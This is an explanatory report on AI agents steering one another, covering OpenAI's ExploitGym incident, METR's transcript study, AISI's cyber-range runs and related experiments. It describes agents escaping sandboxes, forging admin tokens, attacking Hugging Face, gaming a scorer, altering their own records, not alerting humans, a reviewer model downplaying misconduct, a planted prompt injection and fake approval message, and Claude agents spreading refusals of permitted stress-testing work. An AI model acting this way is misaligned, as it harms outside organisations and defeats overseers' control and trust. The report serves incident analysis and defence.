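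Other leftovers did affect later agents. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens. Anyone with this key could create a token for any user, including an administrator. Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found signing-key material in the cache, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Earlier activity had left all of this where anyone could read it without logging in. These agents decrypted the key, forged a token and gained administrator access.

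These agents ran on a different model, which belonged to the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but had different post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). The reuse therefore did not require both groups of agents to run on the same model. However, both models came from one developer, so the case is weak evidence of how an unrelated model would have behaved.

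An agent could pick up the material even if the agent that left it was no longer running and had not meant it for anyone. A filter on messages between active agents would have missed it. A search for malicious programs still running in Artifactory would also have missed it, because agents that can create a new administrator token at any time do not need to leave a program behind.

Dividing agents into small groups would not have prevented this unless each group also started with clean storage. If 20 groups of ten agents use the same store one after another and nobody empties it, an agent in the last group can read whatever remains from its nine peers and the 190 earlier agents, so it has as many potential sources as an agent in a single group of 200.

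Agents also interfered with the evaluation system. At 17:00 on 19 July, one replaced the programs that accepted connections to a live CyberGym challenge. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents then controlled endpoints that other agents were connecting to. An agent in that position might be able to send others false results, but OpenAI does not report that any did.

By then, responders were investigating. A monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access roles, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud-hosted secrets manager and took full control of a machine underneath Artifactory.

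In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for the board. It blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory, then made wider changes to its infrastructure. OpenAI also found credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack on its systems, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

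### The boundaries and what would have held them

Only some of the failures involved an unknown software flaw. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary entry from the security monitoring group SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends familiar remedies: least privilege, short-lived credentials, and isolation for anything that executes code. The last column below applies similar controls to each failure. Its entries are judgements based on the record, since nobody has rerun the incident with these controls in place.

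| Intended boundary | Class of failure | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs exchange nothing | Shared writable storage that every run could list | A read-only package collection, or a fresh private copy for each run |
| Runs use Artifactory only to install packages | Excessive permissions on a shared credential, then anonymous access | A separate download-only identity for each run, and refusal of anonymous requests |
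| Only staff administer Artifactory | Faulty token checks and unsafe processing of package data | A gateway that passes only approved downloads, with the signing key held outside the service |
| Sandboxes cannot reach the internet | Server-side request forgery through a connected service | A package store with no internet connection of its own |
| Code stays inside its sandbox | Escape to the host through software flaws | Stronger virtual-machine isolation and prompt patching, with no useful credentials on the host |
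| A trusted image name returns the trusted image | Cache poisoning | Requests that specify the image's cryptographic fingerprint, which a substitute would not match |
| One run leaves nothing for the next | Readable keys and code in persistent storage | Clean storage for each run, and new signing keys after any compromise |
| Staff stop a run that breaks containment | An alert that did not lead to a shutdown | A rule that communication between separate runs stops the evaluation |

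An offline package store that agents could not change would have removed both the message board and the main way out. Read-only permissions alone would not be enough for a store that fetches packages on demand, because each request for a new package can change what the store holds. The operator would have to fill the store in advance or give each run its own copy.

A store filled in advance cannot supply a package that nobody anticipated, and separate copies take more storage and administration. OpenAI says its original controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. That trade-off should have been easier for ExploitGym than for general research, because the benchmark's tasks are known in advance and an operator can work out much of the software they need.

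The gateway is the least certain remedy in the table. It would expose far less of Artifactory to attack, but agents that found several unknown flaws in one product might also find one in the gateway. Runs can be kept from reading each other's storage even if Artifactory has undiscovered flaws, provided that something outside Artifactory enforces the separation.

### Checking the account against outside records

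Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 27 July, a month before OpenAI's report, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

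Hugging Face used its own platform logs and those of an outside server, which the agents had taken over as a launchpad, to recover about 17,600 actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The dates differ mostly because Hugging Face also counted earlier activity on the launchpad. Both companies report that agents used a file-disclosure flaw and then template injection.

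OpenAI records the first code execution on the launchpad at 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after Hugging Face's first recorded action. The two records may still be consistent. OpenAI's records show that by 03:32 agents were using the board to share instructions for attacking the launchpad, so they had probably been probing it already.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* relays daily counts that also fit OpenAI's account. They show 7,677 actions on 11 July, about 44% of the total. OpenAI says agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers that day.

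Monitoring by the security company HiddenLayer had separately catalogued 544 objects in two public Hugging Face repositories where agents stored tools and stolen data, and the company retrieved 510 of them. Its analysis, republished in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, gives upload times from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July. OpenAI also reports that agents began exchanging commands and results through a public Hugging Face dataset on 11 July. HiddenLayer's records cover less than nine hours, but they are useful because neither of the companies involved in the incident produced them.

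The accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face agree, but they are not fully independent. Hugging Face's summary cites OpenAI's blog post for the sandbox escape, and OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to that post that it had contributed to Hugging Face's review. Hugging Face could check what happened on its own servers, but it did not have comparable access to OpenAI's package store.

OpenAI is the main public source for everything before 9 July, including the first notes, the ignored alert and the failed fixes. Artifactory's release notes support the claim that the software had serious flaws, but do not show when agents used them. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), but they studied the agents' behaviour rather than auditing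 the infrastructure. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, and its validation is known only from OpenAI's description.

Much of the report is unflattering to OpenAI. In it, OpenAI discloses that staff identified the message board on 27 June and let the run continue, which a company trying only to protect its reputation would have had little reason to reveal. These admissions make the chronology more credible, though they cannot show that it is complete.

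The details also emerged slowly. The 21 July disclosure described a highly isolated environment and a flaw in the package proxy, but did not mention that agents had communicated with one another. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation. The following week, Hugging Face's summary still described the attacker as a single agent.

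## Transcripts and messages from the same incident

Infrastructure records show what agents wrote to OpenAI's package store, but not why other agents acted on it. The best evidence of why is in the agents' transcripts, which contain each run's actions and chain of thought (the text a model generates while working out what to do next). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research studied the transcripts at OpenAI over six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

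The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts were as long as dozens of novels. Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of access to the model, and METR took no payment.

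OpenAI also set limits. It chose the dates covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the findings, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. It also discloses that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

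Between visits, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out that the first 285 or so covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. To check the new set, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched for their authors. It found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and a probable author for six more. The fuller set also corrected the investigators' belief, held until the third visit, that the name of the board's leading coordinator referred to a phase of a project.

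Some agents altered parts of their own records. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the cases it found were small, obvious tests.

OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for agents that had come across the board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents it had launched took part in the board, which is at most about 6%, assuming a total of at least 20,000. The figures below therefore describe agents that had found a way to communicate, which most agents never did.

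### From one request to 700 attackers

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

The board's founder also started the search for a way into Hugging Face when it noticed a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had credentials. Another agent took up the search and posted working credentials on 10 July, but most agents kept working on other projects for the rest of that day.

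This changed on the morning of 11 July, when the agent that had found the credentials showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and posted its method. A third abandoned its own project, posted an alert and created a place on the board for work on Hugging Face. According to METR, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack, and agents that had just found the board were quickly joining in.

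About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, 90% joined, though some of them may have helped only briefly. The overall share is probably lower because some runs ended before the attack or reached the board after it had faded.

The post that set off this rise demonstrated to agents that an approach worked and gave them the means to repeat it. It did not need to tell them to do anything.

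The earlier calculation of how steering spreads depends on agents responding to messages independently, and the events of 11 July cast doubt on that. Agents read many messages over several hours, so the 90% is not the effect of a single one. Even so, an operator should not count on most agents ignoring a message that a few have acted on.

The order of events depends on times that METR estimated, because the transcripts did not record when each action took place. METR tested its method on about 139,000 actions whose times it knew. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The rise in participation took hours, so typical errors are too small to have reversed the sequence.

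### Assignments, holds and vetoes

On 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the board's leading coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active.

In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received an assignment traceable to this coordinator, either directly or through agents that had delegated parts of its work. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Even at 17%, one run would have reached about 200 others that were supposed to be isolated from it.

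The coordinator assigned some agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets, and seems to have dropped the search when they found none. Other agents led the attack itself, dividing it into "lanes" and assigning agents to them. All 11 of the agents that GPT-5.6 Sol identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. Many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, so the fall in activity does not show that the others depended on their leaders.

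Agents working on the same files and services could easily undo each other's work, so they developed rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. On one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate checked how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate, and left the file alone.

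The rules did not always work. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal and took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its request to hold off.

In one case, a veto prevented harm to an outsider. An agent found email credentials in a sandbox that agents had broken into, and it considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent. The agent that had first broken into Hugging Face objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent with the credentials dropped the idea.

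The same deference could also encourage misconduct. When one agent found credentials for a cloud service, it noted that nobody on the board had asked for a hold and concluded that it could find out what the credentials gave access to. In both cases, an agent treated its peers as entitled to decide what it could do, although no human had given them that authority.

METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. None of them did so. Some took their concerns to the board.

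### Pressure to sacrifice a run

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags for their tasks. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They also thought an agent that had already seen its flag could never pass, and called such an agent "poisoned".

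Hundreds of agents were trying to get around this check, which OpenAI does not appear to have used. Their belief that it was in place was reasonable, given the benchmark's published scoring rules and their instructions. Agents then spread the belief through the board, for example when the founder told its successor that the scorer was strict. An error can therefore misdirect a lot of work even if every agent repeating it is sincere.

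Agents could also use this belief to persuade each other. The coordinators wanted experiments that would show how the scorer worked but would probably ruin the run of any agent that tried them. The leading coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left.

One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A peer urged it to keep its word, arguing that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that going ahead was fairer. It decided to honour the commitment, though METR could not confirm that it did. Another agent worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but agreed after others told it to go ahead. It reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero.

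These exchanges are the clearest evidence that messages changed what agents did. The volunteers stood to gain little or nothing for their own tasks from the experiments, and the record shows that they were reluctant before they agreed. However, METR found the exchanges by searching for striking cases, so they do not show how often pressure succeeded. Some agents put their own task first. For example, the agent that had invented one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit to the others.

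Honest mistakes also changed how agents behaved. One agent thought it had found a pattern in the restarts that sometimes hit agents' containers without warning. It told its peers that another wave was coming and persuaded some to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time. Corrections could also spread. After one agent tried a dangerous experiment at a peer's urging and stopped responding, others posted warnings not to repeat it, and agents became more careful.

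### The agent that declined

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR quotes one that acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused completely. It came across a Hugging Face account that another agent probably controlled, inferred that this agent had uploaded malicious datasets, described this as malicious activity and decided to stay away. Another agent had a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. It avoided doing either but kept using stolen credentials.

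The refusal shows that an agent could see evidence of the attack and reject it without outside control. METR found that ethical concerns very rarely restrained agents. It searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents recognised they were out of bounds, so it cannot say how often they did.

### What agents hoped to gain

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined the attack around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. The model tagged every reason it found in each agent's chain of thought.

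| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or nearly four reasons per agent. At most 46 agents had an assignment or a wish to help peers as a reason, so at least 54 had neither.

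Messages may still have influenced those 54. The tags record only what an agent hoped to gain, and an agent could want the scorer's code for its own purposes but know only from the board that Hugging Face was vulnerable. The low count for assignments shows that most agents did not need to be told to join, but they might not have joined if they had read no messages.

The counts are also rough, because METR did not have time to check the tags carefully and an agent's stated reasons may not be what drove it. Some agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. For example, the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that logs might contain new ideas even if everything else failed.

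OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions, but METR concludes that agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In METR's sample, about 60% of agents were mainly after information about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. These motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

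METR's account fits the agents' situation better, because many of them were already convinced that their task had no solution. If METR is right, keeping solutions off the internet would not have removed the temptation.

### Rival explanations

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that caused other models to depart from their goals. The impossible tasks and the persistence could have produced much of the misconduct without the messages.

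The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. The agents that came to the board were mostly those that had run out of legitimate options.

OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to participate on the board. This effect is hard to separate from that of impossible tasks, which leave agents with budget to spare.

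Nearly all the agents also ran on the same model. The persistent internal model accounted for about 95% of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%, according to METR. Copies of one model with similar tasks may have the same idea without communicating. The main board's founder didn't know that agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently independently. METR only later found a clear case of an agent examining someone else's mailbox and imitating it.

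Messages can also be more effective when agents share a model. METR noticed that agents often understood notes that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the writer and reader were nearly identical and had similar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts that OpenAI selected for contact with the board, but only about half that share of the attack. It may have been less easily drawn into the attack, but the two models' agents may also have had different budgets or start times.

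Training is another possible cause. OpenAI reviewed one of the internal model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit. If so, the agents were already inclined to look for peers and work with them before the July evaluation began.

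The operator's instructions also seem to have made a difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI changed both at once, so the result does not show which helped. OpenAI also does not say whether the test included messages from other agents.

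Giving the same agents the same tasks and budgets, with and without the board, would directly measure the effect of messages. Neither investigation reports such an experiment. METR had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI says it has withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

Even so, the transcripts suggest that impossible tasks and training probably explain why agents were ready to cheat and to cooperate, while messages better explain why hundreds of them targeted the same company within hours. One agent found the credentials and developed the first successful attack, and most of the other 700 were unlikely to have done the same on their own in that time. If the operator had removed the board, agents would still have tried to cheat, but probably far fewer would have attacked Hugging Face together.

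### Signed messages

Anyone could post to the board under any name. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. A different agent worried that a peer might do this deliberately.

The agents responded by signing messages. To sign, an agent creates a pair of keys, posts the public one under its name and keeps the private one. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Other agents can use the public key to check that the key's owner signed that exact text.

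The practice of signing messages spread quickly. The first key that METR lists appeared at 07:33 and the nineteenth at 09:50. By the end of the day, agents had signed 429 messages, 90 of them from one important coordinator. Some agents verified signatures before acting. One agent planned to sign only approvals and acknowledgements for high-stakes actions.

A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had posted the key, but nobody checked that this agent was entitled to the name it used. An operator could do so by issuing the keys itself. A signature also does not show that the content is true or the request is legitimate. In this case, signing made unauthorised coordination more reliable, because agents could be surer that an approval or a veto was genuine.

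Agents did not always verify signatures. One received a script with a signature that appeared to come from a known peer. It considered whether to verify the signature, ran the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation. For that agent, an unchecked signature was worse than none, because it made a script that anyone could have written look authorised. Anyone who later read the agent's report would also have believed that the authorisation was genuine. Software could take this decision away from the model by rejecting unverified messages before the agent sees them.

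### A reviewer that took the agents' side

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, the second reviewer said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

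A reviewing model is also an agent that reads other agents' output, and this reviewer gave weight to an approval that no human had authorised. The same could happen to a model that monitors agents while they work. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it, though it found no specific case of lying.

Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. METR warns that the summaries may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, and their coordination more impressive.

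This affects some findings more than others. METR counted messages by matching patterns in their text, and the signatures passed a mathematical test, so the model's sympathies had little room to affect either. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what counts as taking part, but most of the actions involved are fairly concrete. The agents' reasons for joining are the most open to bias, because Sol had to interpret what they wrote about themselves.

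## Reports from other organisations' security agents

The agents in the July incident nearly all ran on one model, came from one developer and used one package store, so their behaviour might have been specific to OpenAI. The closest comparison is in the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The report describes agents that began sharing an account less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a model from a different developer, and they met on a public website.

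### The AISI evaluation

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent has to break into. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models on them in 122 total runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to download tools, so they could reach the outside world without having to escape. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

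AISI found 19 actions that went beyond what it had authorised, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions came from one Mythos agent, which mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The maintainer refused the code. This was the most serious behaviour AISI found, but its victims were outsiders, so it is not evidence that agents steered each other.

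According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post that summarises AISI's technical report, the sharing between runs began after another Mythos agent created 145 code repositories on GitHub and exposed its account's access token on a public page. Agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the account and used a shared repository as a message board. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also recovered the token and used the account. It then registered with several outside network services and put a malicious server online from its test machine.

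Accounts of the case differ on whether the first agent meant to share the token. Chaos Labs writes only that the agent exposed it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent leaked it deliberately, for other agents taking the same test, and later left written instructions on how to coordinate. AISI's own summary is closer to the second version, since it describes public messages offering collaboration and instructions for reusing the accounts and artefacts the agent had left behind.

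It is also unclear how far the messages changed what the agents that read them were trying to do. AISI states that later agents "used" what they found, while TechSpot reports that they "followed" the instructions. AISI's account is enough to establish steering, because a credential from one run changed the actions of agents in others, which AISI had not intended. The evidence that agents adopted another agent's plan is weaker. The Sol agent, for example, might have set up its server without the token, using an account of its own. iTnews reports that four Mythos runs independently used public tunnelling services to expose attack tools in much the same way.

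### How similar it was to the OpenAI case

Both cases involved a shared credential, a message board and tasks that some agents believed they could not solve. In several of AISI's runs, a configuration error marked the intended way into the target as out of bounds. AISI doubts that the error fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when their instructions were correct.

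In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that OpenAI's agents, which were probably already looking for ways to cheat, may have been easy to influence because their peers' messages justified what they were doing. He thinks similar reasoning applies to AISI's agents, whose coordination he considers less egregious.

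The AISI case makes it harder to blame OpenAI's training alone. But Anderson suspects that Anthropic also trains its models to work as subagents, in which case both companies' models may have learned the same behaviour in the same way. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), copies of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also started coordinating when given just one configuration line listing a shared message board.

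The most useful difference between the cases is who owned the system the agents shared. OpenAI owned its package store and could have made it read-only. AISI's agents shared GitHub, which AISI did not own, so it needed GitHub's help to remove what they had left there. Two runs that can both post to a public website and read from it have shared storage, however well their virtual machines separate them, and giving each run a private package store would not close this channel.

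AISI discovered the problem when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, not because anyone noticed that runs shared an account. The team found the rest while reviewing all 122 runs. The three lessons in AISI's public report concern internet access, live monitoring, and the design of evaluations, including checks that tasks are solvable. None concerns separation between runs. Tighter internet controls would close the channel between runs if they stopped agents from posting to public sites, but blocking only attacks on outsiders would leave it open.

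### Text and code left for other systems

The Mythos agent that attacked the open-source project also targeted AI systems outside the evaluation. It hid a prompt injection for coding assistants in a bug report. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from the technical report that includes a fake bot message, left for the next AI agent to read. The message falsely claimed that the malicious change had been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it.

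None of the accounts describes an AI agent that was steered by these attempts. The only person known to have run the code was a GitHub user who suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated container. The Mythos agent briefly had full control inside that container and looked for credentials, but found none.

Chaos Labs reports that malicious package information from the 145 repositories in the other Mythos run executed inside at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the packages that a project depends on. Dependabot is a widely deployed security product, but it has no language model that an agent's output could steer. It processed the agent's artefacts automatically, as it does for any repository. GitHub expects such jobs to run untrusted code and isolates each one, and there is no sign that the agent got beyond the containers.

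### Tests that reached real organisations

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. In most of these incidents, the only boundary known to have failed was the one between the test and the outside world, although people often mention them together with the OpenAI and AISI cases.

| Tests | How agents reached outsiders | Evidence that one run affected another |
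|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | AISI allowed internet access | Agents reused a token, an account and artefacts from another run |
| Anthropic, four incidents | A partner's environment had internet access by mistake | None; Anthropic reported no coordination |
| Google, May 2026 | A partner's environment had internet access by mistake | None reported, but few details are public |
| OpenAI, separate from Hugging Face | A partner's environment had internet access by mistake | None reported |

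The reports in the last three rows are not fully independent, because the same security company, Irregular, provided the test environments for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These reports may partly reflect Irregular's mistakes.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers Claude's unauthorised access to three organisations. Claude's prompts wrongly stated that it had no internet access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In *Deviant Machines*, a study of 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) note that Anthropic reported no coordination between the runs.

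The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed that it was on the live internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

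In one of the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security vendor's database. The systems belonged to outsiders, so this does not count as one agent steering another, but the same route exists between sandboxes that share a package store.

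Google's case is the least documented. There was no public technical report, so *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) relies on statements that Google and Irregular gave to journalists. Gemini guessed a password to enter one organisation's systems and used credentials it found in public repositories to enter two others. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases, though only after it had gained access. Raftari notes that the record does not establish that agents shared any state.

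In a separate OpenAI case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly treated a real website as part of the simulation and exploited a basic flaw in it, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* states that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Its examples are sandbox escapes, gaining extra privileges, inventing results and covering tracks. An agent can do any of these alone, so the 44 incidents cannot be counted as cases of one agent steering another.

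### Influence between agents outside cyber tests

Anthropic has disclosed a clearer case of one agent influencing others, though these agents were researching AI misalignment, not attacking anything. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a stress-testing experiment in which one Claude agent recorded discomfort with its assignment and declined to invent new ways for a model to misbehave. Later agents that shared its notebook also declined. The experiment's metrics looked normal, and staff took three days to notice the refusals.

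This was steering even if the agents were right to refuse, because Anthropic had not intended one agent's objection to decide what the others would do. Lemieux and Abouzeid have only medium confidence in the explanation, and copies of one model may have reacted alike without influencing one another.

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude in an espionage campaign, splitting the attack into harmless-looking subtasks that other Claude agents then carried out. Anderson rightly treats this much-cited campaign as an important multi-agent incident. But it was misuse rather than steering, because the hackers were operating the system and wanted its agents to direct each other.

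Ordinary software projects also let agents direct each other through shared text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, found 1,519 cases in which a project instructed its own AI tools. In 71% of them, agents were coordinating other agents. Typically, an agent posts hidden text in a discussion thread to claim a job, waits, and rereads the thread to see whether another agent claimed it first.

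These are coding agents, and the projects seem to want this coordination, but the practice makes defence harder because hidden text addressed to an AI is not by itself a sign of an attack. Where outsiders can comment on the same thread, a false claim might make every agent leave a job alone. A ticket queue shared by triage agents could have the same weakness, but none of the cases above involved one triage agent acting on another's ticket or log entry.

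### What case reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The AISI report shows that agents from two developers can pick up and use a credential from another run, and that a public website can connect runs on separate machines. Operators can act on these findings without knowing how common such failures are.

Case reports are less reliable about why models acted than about what they did. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning about being in a simulation was biased in favour of continuing. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that Anthropic changed its explanation but not its account of what the models did.

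These reports also cannot show how often one agent steers another. Ten of AISI's 122 runs contained an unsanctioned action, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first review found misconduct in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because every AISI run had internet access and the number of Anthropic runs that had it is not public. AISI's runs were also not independent trials, since some agents inherited an account from others. Both figures count misconduct of any kind, not just steering. Estimating a rate of steering would require knowing how many agents came across a peer's artefact and what they would have done without it.

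The reports are also biased because companies may not find or disclose every incident. Google reportedly said nothing publicly at first because it judged that the three organisations had suffered no damage. Anthropic's first review missed a January incident, which the company found only after examining sessions the review had left out.

Steering is probably easier to miss than an attack on an outsider, who may notice and complain. When an agent changes its approach after reading a peer's note, this may not trigger an alarm, and nobody outside is harmed. AISI found its message board only because other activity had triggered an alert, and Anthropic's metrics did not reveal the spread of refusals. The public cases therefore probably understate how often agents affect each other, though they are not enough to estimate by how much.

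METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including whether copies of a model colluded. To measure how often steering occurs, the logs would also need to record cases where an agent read a peer's message and carried on with its own work.

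## Controlled experiments on steering agents through messages, logs and files

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose what each agent reads, so they can count the agents that ignore a text as well as those that act on it. Most steering experiments plant a hostile text, run the system many times and report a success rate, the share of runs in which an agent does what the attacker wanted. A success rate means little without a baseline, because an agent might have done the same thing after reading a different text, or the same text from someone else.

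### Messages between agents

A team of agents can run malicious code even if its members would refuse to do so individually. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested teams built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The teams ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. The attacker controlled only a webpage or file that the user asked the team to open. It contained a false error report, which the agent that opened it passed on to the rest of the team. The team then tried to fix the error by running the attacker's code.

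The paper reports that attacks using a malicious webpage succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average across models, depending on how the team was organised. For some set-ups, these averages do not match the results for individual models in the same table, which average between 48.5% and 76.5%. Some attacks probably failed because the team did not read the page, rather than because it resisted the attack, since teams also failed to read up to 14% of harmless webpages, depending on the model.

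The attack succeeded far more often than two baselines. Standard prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of runs. When the user openly asked for malicious code, the team executed it in 0% to 50% of runs, and Gemini models accounted for 61 of the 67 successes. With GPT-4o, these open requests succeeded in 0% of runs, but the false error report succeeded in 58% to 90% when it reached the model through the team.

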